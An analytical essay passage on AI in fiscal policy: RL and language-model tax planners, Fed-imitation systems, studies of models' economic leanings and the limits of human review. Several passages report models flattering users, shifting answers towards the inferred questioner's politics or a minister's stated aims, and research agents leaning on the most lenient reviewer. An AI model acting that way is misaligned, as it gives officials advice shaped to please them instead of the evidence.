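In an economy simple enough for standard theory to apply, the planner found almost the same tax rates as Saez's more general 2001 formula. In the four-worker game, it beat that formula by 8 per cent on weighted well-being and 12 per cent on equality times productivity. With ten workers, the gains were 2 and 8.6 per cent respectively.

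Among the conventional taxes, the Saez taxes always scored higher than a version of the American system on weighted well-being, but often scored lower on equality multiplied by productivity. The workers and their options were the same in both cases, so the choice of score alone could decide which tax looked better.

When Zheng and colleagues estimated e from incomes and taxes in the game, as an economist would with real data, they got about 0.87. But the Saez formula worked best with e at around 3. The usual estimate ignores workers' effects on each other. A higher tax on the best builder led that worker to buy less wood and stone, which reduced the incomes of the poorer workers who sold them. A machine could therefore carry out the standard estimate correctly and still recommend a poor tax.

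Zheng and colleagues could not give an intuitive explanation of the taxes their planner chose, which in the four-worker game were highest on middle incomes. The simulated workers could lower their tax bills by moving income between years, but could not hide it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the planner's advantage depends on the chosen measure of welfare and on people responding only in ways the simulation includes. Zheng's team described the work as a first step that was not ready for real policy, and their follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), again declined to endorse using their AI policies in practice.

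Later projects replaced the purpose-built planner with a language model. *TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) simulated 50 households over 120 months, using language models for both the households and the government. The researchers prompted the government model to build the society it considered best, gave it past figures for equality and productivity, and scored the results by multiplying the two. They did not tell the model how to trade one against the other, so the balance depended on its own leanings, which other researchers have tried to measure.

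TaxAgent did no better than the American system or the Saez formula for the first 40 months, but had the highest score in the later years. It also produced inflation of about 8 per cent, which Wang and colleagues call healthy but which is four times the Bank of England's target. The score did not include inflation, so TaxAgent was not penalised for it. The economy without taxes was the least productive of the four they tested, whereas in the AI Economist's game it was always the most productive. The two simulations cannot both be right about the same economy, and a planner trained in either one would learn policies that reflect its errors.

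*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulates 100 workers with incomes and backgrounds based on American census data. The researchers set the objective, a sum of well-being in which each worker's weight is one divided by income. They also gave workers opinions about tax. One worker, for example, is an entrepreneur who feels that higher taxes punish success. In the main version, workers lose well-being when they are dissatisfied with their tax, so the effect of a tax on well-being depends partly on the opinions the researchers gave them.

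Karten and colleagues write in their abstract that their language-model planner improves on Saez taxes, but in their detailed results the Saez taxes do better. In the main test, the planner's taxes raised the welfare score by 93 per cent compared with the American system, while a tuned Saez schedule raised it by 114 per cent. The Saez schedule also did better in a simpler test with three tax brackets. The comparison slightly favours the Saez schedule, because its tuning started from the planner's solution. The planner was also a small model by current standards, so a stronger one might close the gap. The workers' skills never change, so the tests leave out an important effect of taxes on whether people train for better jobs.

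*Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting* (Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal, October 2026) moved from invented games to the kind of model that central banks use. A DSGE (dynamic stochastic general equilibrium) model is a set of equations describing how households, firms and policymakers respond to shocks and to each other over time. A language model observes one of six such economies and chooses a policy change, and the simulator calculates the next quarter. The researchers set targets for variables such as inflation and output, and the language model should learn to reduce a "loss", which is the weighted sum of the squared misses from those targets.

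An invented example shows how much the weights matter. Inflation is two points above target and output is one point below. With equal weights, the loss is the sum of the squared misses, 4 + 1 = 5. Raising interest rates would cut the inflation miss to one point but widen the output miss to two, which also gives a loss of 5. The rate rise would reduce the loss from 9 to 6 if inflation counted double, but increase it from 6 to 9 if output did.

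Dubey and colleagues saw something similar when they tested hand-picked actions before any training. In a simulated period of high inflation and weak growth, a small tightening of policy slightly reduced the loss under weights that favoured controlling inflation. A tightening ten times larger, under the standard weights, increased the loss from 369 to 378. Because both the size and the weights changed, the comparison cannot separate their effects. They also found that sensible actions could score badly because the drawbacks came immediately and the benefits later, so training might lead a model to favour doing nothing as the safest option. The designer therefore also has to decide how far ahead to measure results. Their main results tables still contain placeholders, so there is no evidence yet that training in these simulators improves a language model's policy choices.

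A language model's tax advice can reverse when its goal changes. *Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026) gave a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek a simulator built with American data, which it could use to try out taxes before choosing. When told to maximise GDP, it generally chose lower and less progressive income taxes than the same model did without the simulator, and GDP was 8.9 per cent higher by 2025. When told to maximise social welfare, it chose higher and more progressive taxes. Welfare in the final year was 34 per cent higher, but GDP was 11 per cent lower.

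These gains come from the same simulator that the planner used to make its choices, so they show skill at working within the model. The simulator has a mixed record. With yearly updates, its forecasts for output, consumption and capital in 2024 were within 0.8 per cent of the actual figures, but it did not predict the 2020 slump. It also put the share of households doing no paid work at 7 per cent, when the survey figure was 24 per cent, a serious flaw in a tool for judging taxes and benefits. Mi and colleagues compared it with an established model of government debt, and the two gave opposite results on whether heavy early borrowing would raise or lower output. They acknowledge that the comparison cannot show which is correct.

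### Imitating a rate-setting committee

Another way to test a machine's judgement is to compare its decisions with those of experts. *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) tried to reproduce the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. One AI agent interprets financial markets, another drafts three options, and three more play different types of committee member, debate the options and vote. All of them run on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The best version matched 93.75 per cent of the Fed's decisions in 2023 and 2024.

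The system matched the Fed's decision at 15 of 16 meetings, one more than the basic version. The Fed left rates unchanged at nine of the 16, so always predicting no change would have been right 56 per cent of the time. The agents also saw financial markets' odds for each outcome and the committee members' own rate forecasts. By two days before a meeting, market odds are usually a good guide to what the Fed will do. The most informative comparison would be with the outcome markets considered most likely, but Hou and colleagues compared their system with earlier models and a simple regression.

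Some of the answers may also have been in the model's training data. GPT-4o's original training data ran to about October 2023, after the Fed had made all four rate increases in the test. The system also matched every decision in a separate test on 2018, which the training data certainly covered. Hou and colleagues argue that the system's success comes from deliberation, because the agents did better than models relying on what they had learned in training. But a structured debate could also help a model retrieve past decisions from its training data, and they did not test for this. A fairer test would use only meetings held after the training data ends.

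Takano, Hirano and Nakagawa (2025), in *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs*, set a harder task. They chose 60 meetings between 2000 and 2025, left out runs of identical decisions, and did not provide market odds. Their seven agents, running on a smaller version of GPT-4o, predicted 31 decisions correctly, one more than always predicting no change would have. The system never predicted a rise when the decision was a cut, or the reverse, but it identified only four of the 15 cuts. Newer models would probably do better on both tests, though their training data will also cover more of the outcomes.

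Even if a machine imitated the committee perfectly, that would show only that it could make the same decisions. Edward Robinson, chief economist of Singapore's central bank, acknowledged central banks' "collective failure to foresee the persistence of inflation after the pandemic" in a speech reported by the financial technology news site Finextra. A system that perfectly imitated those banks would have made the same mistake. Robinson also argued that AI models could not yet explain their predictions credibly enough to replace central banks' main models.

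For interest rates, people can distinguish good imitation from good judgement by later comparing inflation with the target. They would have no such check on a machine trained to imitate finance ministers. It might correctly predict that a conservative chancellor would cut a payroll tax, but that would not show whether the cut was a good idea.

### The argument from value choices

The case against automating fiscal judgement completely has four steps:

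1. A recommendation on taxes or spending depends on weights between people as well as on facts.
2. Evidence can establish the facts but not the weights.
3. A system that makes recommendations must therefore get its weights from somewhere else, such as its designers, its training text or its user.
4. Adopting those weights is a choice of values, whether someone makes it deliberately or lets it happen by default.

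If all this is right, no amount of data or computing power can reduce fiscal judgement to calculation.

Diamond and Saez accept much of this about their own field. They describe the theory of optimal taxation as first of all normative, meaning that it starts from a view of what society should aim for and works out what follows. However, a machine could advise against some measures without deciding whose gains matter more. If a is 1.5 and e is 0.25, for example, raising the top rate beyond 73 per cent leaves top earners worse off and brings in less revenue, so a machine could advise against it provided that nobody sees making the rich poorer as a goal in itself. But evidence of this kind only narrows the choice, and here it leaves every rate from zero to 73 per cent open. Most budget measures also have losers, or at least people who gain nothing, like the employee on £12,000 in 2023.

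The claim that evidence cannot establish the weights is more controversial. Some philosophers believe that moral questions have correct answers, and if they do, a machine might be better than a minister at finding them. But it would be hard to know whether the machine had succeeded, because no statistics will ever show that g should have been 0.4. People who disagree about a machine's weights can examine its reasoning but cannot measure its error rate.

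A machine can supply weights, as TaxAgent did when its prompt left the goal open, but the argument shows that evidence alone cannot justify them. It does not show that people would choose better weights, or settle who is entitled to choose them, which is a question of democratic legitimacy.

One reply is that politicians can set the weights and leave the rest to the machine, much as British ministers set the inflation target and leave the Bank of England to meet it. Mi and colleagues' planner could follow whichever goal it received. The weights need not favour any one ideology. Saez and Stantcheva (2016), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory*, show that the standard formulas still work when the weights directly express ideas of fairness, including libertarianism, equality of opportunity and poverty reduction.

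Writing the weights down in advance would work well for a narrow question such as the top rate. But a whole budget needs weights between regions, between generations, and between families with and without children, and few ministers could specify them all beforehand. People often discover what they value by seeing what it leads to. A minister might choose a weight g of 0.5, dislike the 57 per cent rate that follows, and change the weight. That is reasonable, but it means she keeps exercising judgement after the machine has started work. A system that produced a table of rates for different values of g and e would help her more than one that produced a single rate.

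The other reply is that a machine could infer the weights from past decisions by running the formula backwards. If a country's top rate is 50 per cent and e is 0.25, the implied weight g is about 0.63. If e is really 0.5, g is only 0.25. An analyst who misjudges how people respond to tax will therefore infer the wrong weights.

Dutch politics offers an unusually good test because all the main parties give detailed tax and benefit plans to the CPB, the government's economic analysis bureau, before every election, as *Redistributive Politics and the Tyranny of the Middle Class* (Zoutman, Jacobs and Jongen, 2016) explains. *Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties* (Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman, 2017) uses those plans to calculate how much weight each party implicitly gave to people at different income levels. Every party gave more weight to people on middle incomes than to the poor,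 and almost none to the rich.

Few parties would defend the first of those choices in public. The economists think political considerations are an important part of the explanation, and parties may have been competing for middle-income voters. If so, the inferred weights reflect election tactics as well as beliefs about fairness. The weights also differed very little from those implied by the existing tax system, so a machine that took its weights from these plans would mostly recommend leaving taxes as they were.

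## The leanings of language models on economic policy

Suppose a chancellor asks a language model whether to cut National Insurance, and the model advises against it. The model may have applied a preference between outcomes, giving more weight to reducing inequality than to rewarding work. It may have made a factual error, wrongly assuming that a tax cut would not lead anyone to work more. Or it may have relied on a default, guessing what the chancellor wanted because she had not explained what the cut was for. People call all three "bias", but they need different responses. The chancellor can remove a default by asking a fuller question and overrule a preference she does not share, but she will notice an error only if somebody checks the evidence.

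Readers cannot tell from a model's advice alone what causes its leaning, just as they cannot tell from a recommended top tax rate of 57 per cent whether the adviser cares more about the rich or expects them to avoid more tax. Researchers therefore use different tests for each kind of bias.

### Preferences between outcomes

One way to isolate a model's preference is to give it all the relevant forecasts, so that it only has to weigh them. Chupilkin (2025) did this in *Left Leaning Models* with a conjoint experiment, a method political scientists use to find out what drives people's choices. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o mini that it was a minister or central bank governor and asked it to score a policy from 0 (definitely reject) to 100 (definitely adopt). The policies were a fiscal stimulus, an interest rate decision, a trade deal, a tax reform and a change in regulation.

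Each policy came with forecasts for seven outcomes, and each forecast had two versions. That makes 128 combinations per policy and 640 scenarios across the five policies, and Chupilkin ran every scenario 100 times. Because he varied the outcomes independently, the difference in average scores between the two versions of a forecast shows how much that outcome affected the scores.

| Outcome | The two versions | Effect on the score |
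|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | Low or high | −16 if high |
| Environmental harm | Pollution falls or rises | −14 if it rises |
| Inequality | Gini coefficient falls or rises by 2 points | −14 if it rises |
| Financial stability | Banks stay stable or come under more risk | −13 if risk rises |
| Public debt | Below 60 or at 90 per cent of GDP | −9 if at 90 |
| Inflation | Near 2 or at 5 per cent | −7 if at 5 |
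| Growth | 0.5 or 2 percentage points above forecast | +3 if 2 |

(The Gini coefficient measures inequality, here on a scale from 0 to 100.)

These numbers imply trade-offs that many finance ministers would reject. In the tax scenarios, faster growth and lower debt together added 13.6 points, while higher inequality subtracted 14. The model would therefore score a tax reform that brought all three almost the same as one that brought none. Chupilkin concludes that language models lean to the left on economic policy.

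The ranking depends heavily on the sizes of the changes, though. Growth beat the forecast in both versions, so even the worse one was good news, and the gap between them was only 1.5 percentage points. The gap in debt was at least 30 per cent of GDP. Per percentage point, growth changes the score by about 2 points and debt by about 0.3, so growth counts more than six times as much. This comparison is no more authoritative than the original one, because nobody has established how much debt is equivalent to a point of growth. Pollution and banking risk were described without numbers, so their effects cannot be rescaled this way. The model's penalties for unemployment and bank failures are weak evidence of left-wing views, since conservatives dislike them too, but its heavy weight on inequality is better evidence.

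When Chupilkin repeated the stimulus scenarios with four other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, unemployment had the largest effect on all of them. That effect ranged from 12 points in one Claude model to 42 in another. All five models are now old, and their successors may weigh these outcomes differently.

A language model that marks down inequality when scoring a policy may still create a great deal of it when handing out money. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) describes tests in which language models had to allocate resources. The models tended to take a utilitarian approach, which aims for the largest total benefit whoever receives it, and often produced severe inequality. They also changed their allocations readily under persuasion.

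### Dividing a national budget

*Social Policy of Large Language Models* (Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán, 2026) set a task closer to a finance ministry's work. It asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-4 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 to divide the social budgets of Spain ($390 billion) and Germany ($1.2 trillion) between 12 areas, such as health, housing and pensions. The prompt described each country's main problems, including youth unemployment and a housing crisis in Spain, and the integration of two million refugees in Germany. Each model did the exercise six times per country, which produced 48 budgets in total.

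On average, the models gave pensions 15 per cent of the money in Spain and 14 per cent in Germany, while European governments spend 40 to 45 per cent of their social budgets on pensions and older people. The models gave housing more than four times its real share and employment about twice its real share. Taken literally, the average plan would cut Spanish pension spending from roughly $165 billion to $60 billion.

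Part of this gap arises because the real shares cover only social spending, while the models also had to allocate money to education, justice and the environment. If those areas took a quarter of the money, matching the real proportions would leave 30 to 34 per cent for pensions, which is still twice what the models allocated.

A real budget is a fair test of whether a model's spending plan is practicable. Most pension spending goes to people who have already retired and whom the state has promised to pay, so a plan that ignores those promises is not practicable. But the budget cannot show whether the models' priorities were wrong, because a government may be spending too little on housing, for example. A departure from current spending is not enough to show bias, since every reform would then count as biased.

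Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán think the models reflect public debate, in which housing and unemployment get more attention than pensions. A simpler explanation is that the prompt stated the total budget but not how the country currently spends it, and presented housing and unemployment as problems to solve. The models may have treated the budget as new money for those problems, in which case their choices would reflect a default assumption rather than a preference. The prompt also mentioned ageing populations, however, which counts against this explanation. Repeating the exercise with current spending figures in the prompt, as the researchers suggest, would help settle the question. A ministry would include these figures anyway, since officials plan from a baseline.

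The averages hide large differences between models, and between answers from the same model. In Spain, Claude gave pensions 26 per cent and GPT-4o gave them 8 per cent. DeepSeek's share for Spanish health care ranged from 7 to 24 per cent across six identical requests, so an official who asked only once could have received either figure. The country where a model was built did not predict its choices well, since the two most similar models were Claude, from the United States, and DeepSeek, from China. The results also do not fit neatly on a scale from left to right, because a left-leaning adviser would not obviously want to take money from pensioners.

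### Errors about cause and effect

A chancellor who shares a model's preferences could still get bad advice from it if the model is wrong about what policies do. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such mistakes favour one side of politics. The study started with 10,490 findings from leading economics and finance journals, each about how one thing affected another in a particular setting.

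Most of these findings are not politically contentious. To identify the contentious ones, the researchers asked four language models, without showing them the result, what a supporter of government intervention and a supporter of free markets would each expect. For example, the free-market supporter might expect a rise in the minimum wage to reduce employment, while the interventionist might expect employment not to fall. By majority vote, the models identified 1,056 findings on which the two sides would disagree. The published result matched the interventionist expectation in 507 cases, the free-market expectation in 371, and neither in the rest.

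Lee and colleagues then gave 20 models the setting of each study and asked them to predict the result. On average, the models correctly predicted 70.3 per cent of the findings that favoured intervention and 59.8 per cent of those that favoured markets, a gap of 10.5 percentage points. Seventeen of the 20 did better on the pro-intervention findings. The other three, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, did slightly better on the free-market findings. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the 17, with a gap of 13 percentage points.

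One possible reason for the gap is that the free-market findings were harder to predict. The researchers asked GPT-5 mini to rate the difficulty of each finding, then compared 352 findings from each side, matched by subject and difficulty. The gap fell only to 9.5 points, and the same 17 models still showed it.

Even with matching, a model may be more accurate on findings that favour intervention only because it has learned what economists usually find. Among the findings that matched one side's expectation, 58 per cent matched the interventionist one. Suppose a model has learned half the answers on each side and chooses the interventionist answer 58 per cent of the time for the rest. It would be right about 79 per cent of the findings that favour intervention and 71 per cent of those that favour markets, a gap of 8 points. The real models behaved roughly this way, choosing the interventionist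 answer 59.5 per cent of the time when they chose one side's answer.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the published research may be skewed, because economists choose which questions to study and journals choose which results to print. They also found that the models' wrong answers were less lopsided than the accuracy gap suggests. For every 100 mistakes by the commercial models, about two more leaned towards intervention than towards markets. For the open models, whose weights anyone can download, the difference was about seven.

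A gap that comes from the literature is still a problem for a finance ministry, because a model that relies on the usual finding will be least reliable when a country's circumstances are unusual, and those circumstances may be why the ministry asked. The gap was also largest in areas where governments spend heavily, at 20 points for health care and 15 for welfare and redistribution, compared with 1 point for trade.

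The labels are another weakness of the study. Versions of GPT, Claude, Qwen and Grok labelled what each side would expect, and models from the same four families then took the test. If those models share a caricature of free-market economics, that would have affected which findings counted as contested. Two economics professors checked 126 of the labels and accepted 94 and 98 per cent of them. However, they were reviewing existing labels, which makes agreement more likely than if they had labelled the findings themselves. The results the models had to predict came from the published studies, so this problem does not affect which answers were correct.

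Lee and colleagues found that the gap remained under five other prompt wordings. Showing a model a related finding first did not reliably correct its answers, even when that finding pointed in the right direction.

### Defaults and the person asking

Most tests of political bias ask models for opinions, and the results are often striking. In June 2026 the Washington Post put more than two dozen political questions to leading models. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that 80 per cent of answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 contained only left-leaning arguments, and that the model supported higher taxes on the wealthy. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93 per cent of the time. Grok 4.3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, gave only left-leaning arguments in 40 per cent of its answers and only right-leaning ones in 33 per cent, according to Business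 Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*

According to *Nagy chatbot-teszt* (2026), a report in the Hungarian newspaper Világgazdaság, the Post asked for 30-word answers, which its journalists graded. Answers this short leave little room for a second point of view, although Gemini usually included one. A finance minister's question would normally come with pages of background.

Newer models can differ even more sharply. In October 2026 the research studio Convovo asked two of them to choose candidates in nearly 500 American elections. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked Democrats in 97 per cent of its answers, while Grok 4.7 picked Republicans in 92 per cent. The researchers had told the models to name one candidate without hedging. The companies' consumer apps declined to choose when asked the same question. The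 test was also about candidates, and a model's choice of party may not predict how it would weigh debt against unemployment.

These answers may not reflect political beliefs held by the models, because an opinion question often doesn't specify who is asking or why, and models seem to infer both. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) compares how models respond when the questioner appears to be on the left or on the right. Every model's answers shifted at least three times as far for a right-wing questioner as for a left-wing one, and models whose ordinary answers were further left also tended to shift further right. Firm left-wing convictions would have made those models' answers shift less. The pattern fits better with models that treat a political questionnaire as coming from someone on the left and give answers that person would agree with.

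Later work supports the idea that much of the lean is adjustable. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), the user's stated ideology shifted the answers of every model and had a larger effect than the user's race, gender, age or education. The wording of the question also affected the answers. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) finds a left-libertarian lean mainly in larger models, and warns against treating it as proof that every model has a stable ideology.

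Direct instructions also have a strong effect. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) reports that models told to adopt left-wing or right-wing economic positions moved in the direction they were told. They moved further to the right than to the left, largely because they had started on the left. However, they rarely combined left-wing economics with traditional social values, or right-wing economics with progressive ones. If a government holds one of those combinations, instructing a model on taxes may also change the model's advice on family benefits.

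A ministry can remove much of a model's default leaning by stating its aims, but the model may then become too agreeable. If the prompt shows that a minister favours tax cuts, the model may give the case for them more weight than the evidence justifies. An independent body such as the Office for Budget Responsibility is useful largely because it is willing to give ministers conclusions they don't want.

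### Human advisers lean too

Human advisers also have leanings. Governments have long taken advice from economists with strong views, and a biased model might still be better than a biased official. None of the three main studies above put its questions to human officials, so they cannot show whether a ministry's own staff would do better.

The best evidence on human fiscal advice comes from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which regularly reviews its member countries' economies and recommends policies. *Reading the Fund* (Amgalan, Cohen-Setton and Korinek, 2026) used three language models to classify the advice in 5,618 reports from these reviews, covering 194 countries from 1978 to 2025. The models classified each report by majority vote as recommending tighter fiscal policy (through higher taxes or lower spending), looser policy or no change. Their classifications matched the researchers'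 own in more than 90 per cent of the 105 cases checked.

The IMF advised tightening in the near term in 83 per cent of cases and loosening in only 11 per cent. For the medium term, 93 per cent of its recommendations were to tighten. This strong lean is in the opposite direction from GPT-4o mini's modest concern about debt. It may be justified, because many of the countries had debts they needed to control. The advice also varied with circumstances. For each extra percentage point by which an economy was running above its normal capacity, the IMF was about 1.5 percentage points more likely to recommend tightening.

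The person who led the review may also have mattered. *Reading the Fund* (Amgalan, Cohen-Setton and Korinek, 2025), an earlier version of the work, compared IMF mission chiefs by where they had studied. Economists associate coastal "saltwater" universities, such as Harvard and MIT, with using fiscal policy to fight recessions, and "freshwater" universities, such as Chicago, with more scepticism about it. The 2025 version reported that saltwater graduates adjusted their advice more to the state of the economy, while freshwater graduates were more inclined to recommend tightening whatever the conditions.

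The 2026 revision overturned that result. It found little systematic difference between the two groups, but both adjusted their advice to economic conditions more than mission chiefs who had studied elsewhere. An adviser's training still seems to affect the advice, but not along the familiar ideological line. The revision covered more years, used more of the text in each report and classified it with newer language models. Because all three changed together, comparing the two versions does not reveal which change altered the finding. The reversal does show that a measurement of human bias can be fragile even when it is based on thousands of documents.

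The IMF comparison weakens any argument that governments should reject AI advice simply because it leans towards certain policies. But the IMF's lean is well known. Critics have long joked that its initials stand for "It's Mostly Fiscal", and a finance minister who receives another recommendation to cut the deficit can allow for that. A language model's lean is harder to allow for because it varies with the model, the task and the wording of the question.

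### When many governments use one model

A model's lean can also cause many governments to make the same mistake at once if they all rely on its advice. Suppose 20 governments ask whether a spending cut will help their economies, and each has an adviser with a one in ten chance of getting the answer wrong. If the advisers make their mistakes independently, about two governments will receive bad advice, and there is almost no chance that all 20 will. If the governments all rely on one model that gives them all the same answer, there is a one in ten chance that all 20 receive bad advice. The expected number of mistakes is the same, but the damage may be greater because countries that cut spending at the same time also buy less from each other, which deepens the slowdown in all of them.

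This risk is not new, because the IMF already advises nearly every country. But the IMF's reports come from hundreds of mission chiefs with different backgrounds, and it publishes many of them for other economists to criticise. Its advice became more responsive to weak economies after the 2008 financial crisis, but the change took years, and anyone could compare the documents.

A model that plays many different advisers may still give a narrower range of opinion than real people would. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) compares a survey of company finance chiefs with answers from a language model playing similar people. Average optimism was close, at 58.6 out of 100 for the simulated group and 60.8 for the real one, but within each quarter the simulated finance chiefs disagreed with each other about 25 per cent less. The study concerns business optimism rather than fiscal policy, so it is indirect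 evidence, but it suggests that a ministry could find a model's average answer reasonable and miss the loss of dissenting views.

Some governments will choose different vendors. Russia's finance ministry, for instance, has looked at tools from Sber and Yandex. How much the advice differs between vendors depends on the subject. GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 chose the same candidate in fewer than a tenth of the American races. On economic questions the models have looked more alike. All five in Chupilkin's experiment gave unemployment the highest priority, and all four sets of budgets gave pensions too little money. A government that consults a second company's model on economic policy may therefore get the same advice.

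How much a model's lean affects policy also depends on how closely officials follow its advice. In an experiment by Fisher and colleagues, described by Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán, people divided a budget between four areas of government before and after talking to a language model with a liberal, conservative or neutral slant. Their budgets moved towards the model's slant, even when it conflicted with their original views. People who knew more about AI were still affected, but less so. Finance officials have more expertise than the typical volunteer and work with real constraints, so the effect on them could be smaller.

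A vendor can also change the adviser for all its customers at once. Developers often adjust a model by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a smaller set of examples. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) fine-tuned models on material with a subtle political slant, including left-leaning material about economics. It then asked them 1,506 questions from American opinion surveys and measured how much closer their answers were to Democrats' than to Republicans'. The difference was 0.034 after training on balanced economic material and 0.073 after training on left-leaning economic material, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match with a group's opinions. The shift was small, but it extended to subjects that the training material had not covered. An update made for one purpose can therefore unintentionally change a model's advice on something else.

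One advantage of language models over human advisers is that researchers can test them exhaustively, whereas no official would answer Chupilkin's questions 64,000 times. But the results apply only to the version tested. In Lee and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Flash was 10 points more accurate on findings that favoured intervention, while the newer Gemini 3 Flash was almost equally accurate on both kinds. A finance ministry that switched from the older model to the newer one would have gained a more even-handed adviser without seeking one, and would have had no assurance that the next version would be as even-handed.

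## When expert review of AI advice works

A vendor's next update can change a model's leanings, so a ministry has to rely on the people who check each piece of advice. Russia's finance minister, for example, said that a human always makes the final decision on AI advice about the budget. But a person can approve advice without being able to find its flaws.

Expert review of AI advice works only if the reviewer has the competence to recognise errors, the time and information to look for them, the authority to reject the advice, and a reason to check carefully.

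### A costing the night before the budget

Suppose a Treasury official has to approve a costing on the evening before a budget. The chancellor has decided late to cut the main rate of National Insurance by two percentage points, and a language model has drafted the costing note. The note contains one serious error. It applies the cut to all earnings above £12,570, when the cut should stop at £50,270, so the measure looks more expensive than it is.

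The official's competence matters because the obvious check won't reveal the error, which affects only people who earn more than £50,270. She might work out the gain for the average worker on £35,400, get £457, and find the same figure in the note. An official who knows the tax well would also work out the gain for someone on £80,000, which is £754, whereas the faulty method gives £1,349.

That check takes two minutes if she has the calculation. If she has just the finished note, she can only compare its total with her own sense of what such a cut should cost. A better check would require the tax authority's model, and the people who run it may have gone home.

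AI can make this shortage of time worse, because it produces drafts faster than people can check them. Schools Week's *DfE plans to use AI to help answer your emails* describes a Department for Education tool that cuts the time to draft a reply to the public from 30 minutes to one, with a member of staff reviewing every draft. If a proper review takes ten minutes, it has gone from a quarter of the time spent on each reply to about nine-tenths. Any further time saving would have to come mainly from checking less. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, told the Financial Times that human oversight can fail because the overseers have tight schedules and many cases, according to the school's *In the Media* (2025).

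The official also has the formal authority to refuse, but it is hard to use because the chancellor's speech is already written, and refusing would mean dropping the measure or announcing it without a reliable figure. The OBR can refuse more easily because it can publicly decline to certify a late costing, as it did in October 2026.

Criticism can have little effect when nobody has to act on it, as an experiment on AI research agents illustrates. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes how agents spent up to six days on the main questions from two unpublished papers and used AI tools to review their own drafts. The reviews raised many of the problems that human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and the experts rejected both of the agents' papers. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research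 assignment* adds that the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient review tool.

The official also has little incentive to check carefully. If one costing in 20 contains a serious error, someone who approves them all unread will be right 95 per cent of the time. Querying a sound costing causes an immediate delay, while an error she misses may never be discovered, because nobody routinely checks costings afterwards. She would have more reason to look carefully if she expected to be held accountable for the errors she missed.

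She could therefore be an excellent economist and still approve the faulty note. The Treasury could then truthfully say that an expert had reviewed it.

### Do officials trust machines too much?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Much of the debate about it in government goes back to Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveyed 41 policies that required people to oversee algorithms. It concluded that people generally cannot provide the oversight required, and argued that the policies can do harm because the promise of human oversight makes it easier to adopt a faulty system. Spatola's *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026) questions whether people can oversee algorithms effectively under the latest American proposals.

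In *Public Administration Meets Artificial Intelligence*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call for more research on how people in government respond to algorithms, which they had earlier studied in experiments in the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Automation bias would lead people to follow the algorithm more often than the expert, but the researchers found no evidence that they did.

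A second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. The researchers call this selective adherence, which means accepting advice when it fits what people already believe. When they repeated the study with 1,345 civil servants, they again found no automation bias, and they found no selective adherence either. They suggest that a recent scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the Dutch childcare benefits system had made officials more careful.

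These results weaken the claim that people defer to machines because they are machines. Green's main objection still holds, because a reviewer who places no special trust in computers will still miss errors if she lacks the time or knowledge to find them. Selective adherence may also be the greater danger in a finance ministry. Officials who know that the chancellor wants a tax cut might quickly accept a low estimate of its cost but question a high one for days. However, the experiments tested simple predictions about teachers, and a 12-page note in fluent prose could affect readers differently.

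More recent evidence from British government comes mainly from trials of AI tools, which measured time more than errors. *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report* (Thomas and Woolgar, 2025) describes a three-month trial in which the Department for Business and Trade gave 1,000 staff access to Microsoft's AI assistant. Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) reports that the assistant saved most users some time, especially on writing, but that some other tasks took longer. The evaluation found no evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive.

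The same department's study of Redbox had a similar pattern. The Department for Business and Trade designed Redbox to let staff upload documents, ask questions about them and get summaries, and the tool sped up research but slowed down data analysis. Data analysis may have slowed because staff were finding and correcting mistakes, which would be a good sign, or because the tool was poor at the job. The published summary does not show which. The department has since developed its version into DBT Assist, as Dennen and Chernbumroong explain in *From Redbox to DBT Assist*, so the results may not apply to what staff use now.

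The evidence that government programmers edit what AI gives them is clearer. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Government coders using AI to each save 28 days a year* describes a trial in which more than 1,000 technical staff used only 15 per cent of the AI's code without changes. An edit is not always a correction, but the figure does not suggest blind trust. Programmers can also spot errors more easily than the Treasury official can, because faulty code often crashes or fails a test, while a costing that ignores the upper earnings limit still produces a believable figure in the billions.

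Civil servants in general do not seem complacent either. *Back civil servants to 'rewire Whitehall', report urges*, from the civil servants' union the FDA, describes a survey of 2,067 civil servants. Of these, 79 per cent were at least slightly concerned about AI in their organisation. Only 3 per cent gave an example of something that had gone wrong, which could mean that errors are rare or that few people notice them.

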